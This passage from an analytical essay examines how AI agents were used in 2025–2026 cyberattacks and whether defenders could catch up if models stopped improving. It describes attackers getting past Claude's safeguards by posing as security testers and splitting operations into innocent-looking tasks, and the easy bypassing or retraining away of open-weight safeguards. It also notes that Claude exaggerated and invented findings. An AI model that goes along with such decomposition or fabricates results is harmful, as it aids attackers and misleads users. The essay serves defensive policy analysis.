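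Midnight Blizzard was already very capable, so AI may have added little to what it could achieve in a single operation. But such groups used to have to spend time and money replacing tools that defenders had learned to recognise. Rebuilding the tools automatically takes much less of both.

### Campaigns that agents mostly ran themselves

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first large cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of them.

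The attackers built a framework that split each operation into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked innocent on its own. Once a person entered a target, Claude explored its internet-facing systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It then waited for a person to approve the attack. People also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take.

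Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work and the model does the rest as well as they would, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

In this campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Most of their tools were also ordinary open-source programs for security testing. A Chinese state group could have attacked the same 30 organisations without AI, so AI mainly saved it labour.

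In 2026 the same way of working spread to criminals and individuals, whose gains are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several cases:

- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another theft, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did almost all of this work.
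- A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, paying for none of the AI involved. The whole month-long campaign ran on stolen *API keys*, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it on at least four sites.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network devices. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month.

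The ShinyHunters affiliates also said they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If true, this is the closest any criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report came to controlling physical equipment.

| Case | Attackers | Targets | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Chinese state group | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 | No figure |
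| Mexico, 2025–26 | One person or a small group | No figure | 9 government agencies |
| Political activism, 2026 | One person | 42 | At least 14 |
| Exploit group, 2026 | Several people, two of them students | About 50 | At least 2 |
| Switzerland, 2026 | Unknown | 5 confirmed attacks | 4 |

The rows can't be compared as success rates. In Switzerland, for instance, victims came forward voluntarily, and companies couldn't report failed attacks they never noticed. But the table does show that individuals can now run campaigns against dozens of organisations. Anthropic thinks this used to require a team, which is probably true of most attackers, but not all. In 2014 and 2015, the hacker known as Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, broke into two companies that sold surveillance software.

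The students are weaker evidence that AI helps novices. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, so they were already well on their way to becoming professionals.

By November 2026, such attacks no longer required much preparation. Anyone could download free agent frameworks such as PentAGI, which automate an attack from exploration to theft. The Swiss agency said the number of AI attack tools freely available online had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News reported that Italy's national response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. The British NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took internet-facing services offline.

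These agents exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords, login details left in public code and badly configured servers. This fits Anthropic's distinction between autonomy and harm. Some of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Agents make an attack cheaper while the attacker's potential gain stays about the same, so their main effect is to make more targets worth attacking. That should produce many more small and medium-sized incidents, but it does not by itself make the largest ones worse.

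### How reliable are the accounts?

Here too, much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report on the Chinese campaign contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that would let outsiders look for the same attackers in their own records. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report for this reason. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-weight models regulated out of existence.

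Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, recalled that some security professionals hated the report and considered it a distraction, while others learned a lot from it. Joyce found it important and "really scary", according to *Machine patience defeats human defenders* (2026).

Anthropic said it published the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences, and argued that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. Neither point answers the complaint about missing evidence, but the company's 2026 report includes technical indicators for several cases. Outside evidence has also improved. Microsoft published its own account of a method the Russian operator used to infect hotel guests' devices through the Wi-Fi. In Mexico, Gambit recovered the attacker's files, so the case does not depend on an AI company's word. Attackers' use of agents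 for much of their technical work is now well established, but the attribution of the 2025 campaign to the Chinese state still rests mainly on Anthropic's judgement.

Gambit and Dragos have commercial interests too. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so its restrained conclusion is more credible because it would have profited from a more alarming one. Its view that AI brought no new industrial capability and the US agencies' description of the Siemens scripts as an "evolution in threat actor capabilities" can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the techniques were already available to specialists but new to the people using them. The agencies' point matters more here because the Uplift premise is about particular attackers.

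None of these cases has a proper comparison group, because nobody can watch the same attacker run the same campaign without a model. Anthropic tries to measure uplift by asking how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. There is strong evidence that AI made attacks faster, since agents sent several requests a second and finished some break-ins in two or three hours. There is weaker evidence that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The best example is Monterrey, where the model supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked.

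The record also has gaps that could hide worse cases. Attackers often use different companies' models at different stages of an attack, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so no single company sees all of it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware may be invisible to every company. Most of the documented cases also involve models weaker than the best ones of December 2026. For example, the Chinese campaign took place before Mythos Preview existed. Past misuse therefore probably understates what an attacker could do with the strongest current models.

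### Why crime statistics don't settle it

Aggregate figures don't depend on which attackers an AI company catches, but they can be vague or poorly supported. In CBS News' October 2026 article *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to an agent that runs the whole attack. In 2025, MIT's business school withdrew a paper that attributed about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to groups using AI, after security researchers objected that it had little evidence for this.

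Ransom payments don't show a simple effect of AI either. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that they fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, while AI models were improving quickly. Police had disrupted LockBit, one of the largest gangs, and more victims were refusing to pay. Payments might have fallen further without AI, but we can't tell from the total.

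Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Most of this fall happened before AI models were much use for writing exploits, so a further fall in 2026 could reflect either a large effect of AI or the continuation of the earlier trend. The NCSC's forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on known flaws by 2027 is plausible given what models can do, but it isn't evidence that the increase has happened.

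Insurance losses depend on who buys cover, what the policies exclude and whether a few very large claims fall in the same year. They also reflect AI's effects on both attackers and defenders, which can offset each other. If AI led attackers to try twice as often and helped defenders stop half of the attempts that would once have succeeded, losses might barely change.

It is also hard to tell which attacks involved AI. The Italian response team warned that an agent's individual actions can look like normal traffic, and an investigator who finds a stolen password in use may be unable to tell whether a person or a model entered it. Some of the rise that national agencies reported in autumn 2026 may come from investigators looking harder for AI. A more useful study would compare the number and quality of particular gangs' intrusions before and after they adopted agents.

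In the autumn of 2025, hackers with no known help from AI forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, well above the threshold for a severe event. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility. If AI helps criminals like these break into several times as many companies, they could cause more events of this size without using more sophisticated attacks.

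## What would keep changing for attackers if models stopped improving?

Even if the best AI models never improved again, a criminal gang could be more dangerous in December 2027 than in December 2026. It could probably download a model about as good as today's best. Each attempted attack would cost less, and the gang would have better software for running agents and another year to learn how to use them.

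### Open-weight models would catch up

The best models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private and can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Open-weight models have consistently been behind. Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open one and counting the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind on individual hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for the next version, GLM-5.3.

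Open-weight models stay behind closed models because the closed models keep improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months for AI abilities in general and notes that the gap "resets every release cycle", which would stop happening in a plateau. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace on hacking skills, they would reach the December 2026 level between about April and July 2027.

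It could easily take longer. These lags compare publicly available models, and companies hold back some stronger ones. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first signs were mixed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. But it took over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

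eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in August, compared with 78 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Z.ai attributed the model's gains entirely to further training of the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, but this was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

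How quickly competitors caught up with the leading developers would also depend on what caused the plateau. A worldwide ban on training stronger models, or a severe chip shortage, might stop the competitors as well as the leaders. If the leaders had instead reached a technical limit, their competitors could keep improving until they reached it too.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot AI tried to limit the danger of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, on a broad index of AI abilities. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training on text and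 code.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's disclosure that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the later training. It removed both from the version it meant to publish but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested how well the model could write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain from the extra training.

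An attacker could make up much of this loss by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved 81 percent of tasks in three attempts would succeed about 42 percent of the time on a single attempt and would solve about 94 percent of tasks in five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and some may be beyond the published model however often it tries, but the calculation suggests that the cuts did more to raise the cost of exploits than to prevent them.

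Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This policy restrains a developer only while the frontier is moving. Three months into a plateau, Moonshot could release the weights of a model as good as the best public ones without breaking its rule.

### Why nobody can take a published model back

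Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy the files to their own computers and to other websites. The developer can delete the original, but it can't delete or update the copies or see how people use them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day.

People with the weights can also retrain the model, and AISI notes that they can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. These models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However,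 the filtered models could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

Protection against hacking is likely to be weaker for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot filtered it in later stages of training, starting from a base model it had already published. Exploit writing overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove all of it without making the model much less useful. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, which gives anyone who retrains a model a ready supply of practice problems. The jumps from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 and from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro show how much a model can gain from further training. But they required the skill and computing power of a large AI company, so a ransomware gang could not simply repeat them, though a state might.

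### Cheaper attempts

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that this is a faster decline than for any earlier transformative technology.

AISI's tests give some idea of how this affects the cost of hacking. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, at $0.28. But the cheapest model was not always a good substitute. A full-length run on a simulated network cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

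Costs are falling partly because smaller models can now do what only large ones could do before. Smaller models could keep improving even after the best ones stopped. But if researchers had run out of ideas for better models, they might also run out of ideas for cheaper ones, and prices would then depend mostly on hardware.

Hardware has been improving quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. The chips already in use would keep running through a plateau, and some that companies now use to train larger models might become available. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds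 of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones.

It is less clear that computing capacity would keep growing. Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect better models, and they might cancel orders if they stopped expecting them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that growth has already slowed from its 2023 peak. More capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

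Attackers would need very little of the world's computing capacity. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network for $168 a run. At that price, an attacker held back by cost could probably succeed with a slightly cheaper model, without waiting for a new generation of data centres.

### When an attack pays

An attack for money is worth attempting if the expected payment is greater than the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt to extort a small hospital has a 1 percent chance of yielding $50,000, or $500 on average. A skilled criminal who spends two days on it, and could earn $400 a day elsewhere, loses $300 on average. An AI agent that does the same work for $50 makes an average profit of $450.

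The table extends the example to two other targets. It assumes that an attempt costs the same whatever the target.

| Target | Chance of payment | Payment | Highest cost worth paying | Person, $800 | Agent, $50 | Agent, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | Profit | Profit | Profit |
| Small hospital | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | Loss | Profit | Profit |
| Village water utility | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 | Loss | Loss | Profit |

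Large manufacturers were already worth attacking before AI, so the cost of an attack did not protect them. Small hospitals and village utilities were safe partly because nobody could make money from attacking them. As attempts get cheaper, they lose this protection, even if their computers and the model attackers use stay the same.

They would also need much better security to get it back. To make the attack unprofitable, the hospital has to reduce the attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent if each attempt costs $50, and to less than 0.01 percent if each attempt costs $5.

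Some costs would not fall so easily, such as those of negotiating with victims, laundering the money and avoiding arrest. If these came to $10,000 for each successful extortion, an attempt on the hospital would be worth only $400. A gang with a thousand victims might also lack the people to negotiate with them all. Governments can lower the expected payment too, for instance by banning ransoms.

The budget limits a saboteur who doesn't expect to be paid. With $100,000, a saboteur could pay for 125 attempts at $800 or 2,000 attempts at $50. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the lower price would raise the expected number of successes from about one to 20. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because an agent that fails against a common type of firewall at one site will probably fail against it at others. But if the agent gets past that firewall once, it may be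 able to do so at many sites.

### More from the same model

Attackers would also learn to get more out of a model that had stopped improving. Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025) describes Incalmo, a toolkit Anthropic developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The model chooses each step in general terms, and Incalmo turns that choice into precise commands, handling details where the model would otherwise make mistakes. With the toolkit, models with no special training in hacking could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines.

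A bigger token budget can help attackers as much as a better model. Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, could do hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, it could do tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of task the best models could handle was doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. Falling prices would make such budgets routine, although each further increase would probably help less.

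Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the security company Aisle claims its system of agents already outperforms Anthropic's Mythos in several tests. If so, people outside the leading AI companies can make up for a weaker model with a good scaffold. The break-in at Hugging Face, where agents shared their discoveries, suggests that larger teams of agents would help further.

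An experiment by Epoch AI shows how knowledge of this kind could spread. Mozilla, like many makers of open-source software, publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. This delay, known as the *patch gap*, gives attackers a head start. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, asked GLM-5.3 to exploit the gap in Firefox. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

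Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. Few small gangs would spend that much to find out whether the idea worked. Once someone has shown that it does, others can copy or buy the method and pay only about $1,000 per successful attack. Criminals already rent ransomware to each other in this way.

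A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues thought it might succeed with better prompts or a stronger open model.

A plateau might give attackers more reason to invest in such tools. Today, a scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses may be useless when a better model comes out a few months later. If models stopped improving, a gang could refine the same tool for years, and newcomers would have time to learn it.

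### How much time do access controls buy?

Companies with closed models use several controls to keep these abilities from attackers. They train models to refuse harmful requests or use separate filters to block them. They also monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests, so that they can ban the account. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic and OpenAI also make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at writing exploits. Restricted release, as with Mythos Preview, is an even stricter control.

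These controls can fail, as they did in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and against the activist who used stolen API keys, but they make attackers work harder. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at Z.ai or any other provider of GLM-5.3.

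The best argument for the controls is that they give defenders time. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The controls may also slow the open-weight developers. One way to improve a model is *distillation*, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, there is less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that this may be part of the reason Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking.

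But the safeguards on closed models may hinder attackers only for a short time. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and held them back for only two weeks of safety evaluation. By September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Once an open model can do everything a closed one can, an attacker who meets a refusal can switch to the open model, while the closed model's identity checks still inconvenience honest security researchers.

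Some controls can still work after a model's weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most criminals would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company. Those companies could check their customers and watch for attacks, although the Firefox experiment suggests that they do little of this now. A well-funded group or a state could avoid those companies by buying its own machines.

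While models keep improving, controls on the newest ones can keep attackers several months behind indefinitely. If models stopped improving, each control could only delay the spread of a fixed set of abilities once. No public test has shown an open-weight model taking over a network as well defended as Zero Energy, so the controls on the Astra models still seem to offer some protection in December 2026. They would probably lose most of their value during 2027 if open-weight developers kept catching up at their current pace.

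A plateau would take away attackers' advantage of surprise, since defenders would have a fixed set of tools to prepare against. GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack on Firefox took 12 hours, and Mozilla now releases updates every week. As long as models keep improving, any release schedule Mozilla adopts may soon be too slow. In a plateau, Mozilla could measure how fast the best model works and set its schedule to match, leaving some margin for cheaper attempts and better scaffolds.

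## Would defenders catch up if models stopped improving?

The best reason to think defenders would catch up is that a model of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a program. Defenders can run the same model on the same code, and once they have fixed everything it can find, an attacker with that model has nothing left to exploit. While models keep improving, defenders can't reach this point, because each new model can find more flaws.

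But finding a flaw protects a machine only once someone has written a fix and the machine's owner has installed it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but writing and installing fixes haven't sped up as much.

### More searching helps attackers first

Scholars have argued for years about the *offence-defence balance* in hacking, meaning how much a given technology or investment helps attackers compared with defenders. Most seem to think that attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) addresses the more tractable question of how the balance changes when both sides put more effort into finding flaws.

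In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker ends up with, on average, *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each side finds 10, the attacker gets 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25, which is the maximum. If each finds 90, the attacker gets 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker gets none. Extra effort therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to defending a border, where a small army leaves gaps that an invader can exploit, but a large enough army can cover the whole line.

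When each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, the defender's work removes only one of the attacker's zero-days. This is why some experts have doubted that looking for flaws is worth the trouble. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers know about, and this holds in the model as long as both sides find only a small share.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might make this happen. If AI stopped improving, attackers and defenders would often be using the same AI model, or AI models of similar ability, so the overlap could be large.

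Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the effect of automation was ambiguous in the short run, but that in the long run it would decisively favour defenders if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than developers added new ones. They also assumed that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which is much less safe to assume for a power station than for a web browser.

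### A stock of hidden flaws

A second toy model, with invented figures, allows for new flaws. Developers add ten a month to a widely used program. Attackers find each hidden flaw at a rate of 0.05 a month, and defenders at 0.15. The number of hidden flaws, *S*, changes by 10 − 0.20*S* a month, so it settles at 10/0.20 = 50. Attackers then find 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 flaws a month before defenders do, and defenders find the other 7.5 first.

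Now suppose the developers use AI to check new code before release, and this removes 80 percent of new flaws. Only two a month get through, so the stock settles at 10 and attackers find 0.5 a month.

Searching faster after release helps less if both sides do it. If AI makes attackers and defenders ten times as fast, the stock of flaws falls to 5, but attackers still find a quarter of new flaws first, or 2.5 a month. To lower that number, defenders have to speed up more than attackers or release software with fewer flaws.

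The move to faster searching is also dangerous in itself. When both sides become ten times as fast, 50 old flaws remain, so attackers initially find them at a rate of 25 a month. After two months, the rate falls to about 3 a month. In total, attackers find about 11 more flaws than they would have at the steady rate.

A head start would prevent most of this, but only if defenders used it to fix the flaws. If they had the faster tool for two months before attackers got it, the stock would already be down to about 8, and attackers would begin at about 4 flaws a month instead of 25.

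### A fix is not yet a repair

Even a prompt fix doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. In the toy model, defenders publish 7.5 fixes a month, so a machine whose owner takes two months to install each one has 15 publicly known flaws at any time. The table shows how this number depends on the delay.

| Time until the owner installs a fix | Known flaws on the machine | With checks that remove 80% of flaws before release |
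|---|---|---|
| One week | About 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Two months | 15 | 3 |
| Two years | 180 | 36 |

Most of these flaws would be useless for any particular attack. But an attacker hardly needs zero-days against a machine that is two years out of date. Finding flaws faster after release doesn't help such a machine, and at first it makes things worse. In the tenfold example, defenders publish about 34 extra fixes during the transition, and each one shows attackers where a flaw was. Checking software before release helps every owner, including those who are slow to update, but only with new software.

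The patch gap can last much longer in old versions of a program, because developers sometimes fix a flaw in the main version but forget to fix it in older ones that people still use. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find. Many open-source projects keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that this secrecy now gives less protection, because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

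### Can AI write the fixes?

If models could write reliable fixes as quickly as they find flaws, one of the delays, the time it takes to write a fix, would almost disappear. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers (86 percent) and fixed 43 (68 percent). The average patch took 45 minutes, and a task cost about $152. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and fixed 25 percent.

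The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They fixed 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, according to CyberScoop. This is worrying because much of the software in industrial equipment is written in C. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 real flaws in a follow-up programme, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The competition was easier than ordinary maintenance in some ways. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the planted flaws resembled old ones and that the systems got ready-made test programs as starting points. But the judging was fairly strict. A patch had to keep the program working, and the organisers tested it against crash-causing inputs from all the teams, so a system couldn't score by blocking only the input it had found itself. The systems also used models from 2025, and today's would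 probably do better.

There seems to be no reliable general figure for how often AI-written fixes are wrong. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second in the competition, reported that its system was more than 90 percent accurate, but the scoring covered bug reports as well as patches. The scoring also penalized mistakes lightly. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team that was right only half the time lost 6 percent of its score on a challenge.

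A plant can't tolerate mistakes so easily. A bad patch may leave part of the flaw in place or break something that no test covers. If 1 percent of fixes caused a fault, an owner who installed 180 of them without testing should expect about two faults, and the CrowdStrike accident showed how much damage a single faulty update can do. Testing reduces this risk but adds delay. In most cases, people therefore still make the final decision. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic's scanning product suggests fixes, but a person has to approve each one before it goes into use.

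### Project Glasswing and the queue of unfixed flaws

The largest attempt to give defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic initially gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

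Companies that own their code have fixed flaws quickly. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast mostly because they were fixing their own software. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right and write a fix. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

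The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) shows how its scans of open-source software stood on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

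Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of 530 severe ones, or 14 percent, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had just begun. The share has not risen since, but Anthropic has kept sending reports, some of them only days old in November, so we can't tell from this share how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. A patch also counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if no one has installed it.

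VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, rated six as low severity and was still assessing nine. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed a far higher share of findings, 94 percent, partly because they count a real bug as confirmed even if the maintainers would never fix it.

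VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This may be a sign that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck believes, but we would also expect few attacks if defenders found the flaws first and fixed them. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether Glasswing prevented attacks or just found flaws that attackers had no interest in using.

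VulnCheck also reports that more than 1,600 findings in the ledger are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are weak evidence that repeated searches with similar models find the same flaws. That would help defenders if models stopped improving. VulnCheck thinks the duplicates arose because other people found the flaws before Anthropic disclosed them, but that explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

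In a few clear cases, different teams have also found the same flaw. In September, VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to an earlier VulnCheck analysis, the security company Aisle had already found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, which secures a large part of internet traffic.

Bugs seem more likely to get fixed when the report includes a fix. Trail of Bits runs a project that sends maintainers fixes along with its reports, and its *Issues found* lists 1,357 confirmed bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, about a third, compared with Anthropic's 12 percent, although the two projects cover different software and count different kinds of bugs. GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer reports. In their pilot, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked ones for six projects (Wolf and Cochran,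 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

A plateau would give maintainers time to work through the queue, which keeps growing. Money would also help. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for patching and for automating fixes (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). But credits pay for computing, and the scarcest resource is the attention of the few people who know each program well.

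### Why power stations and water utilities lag behind

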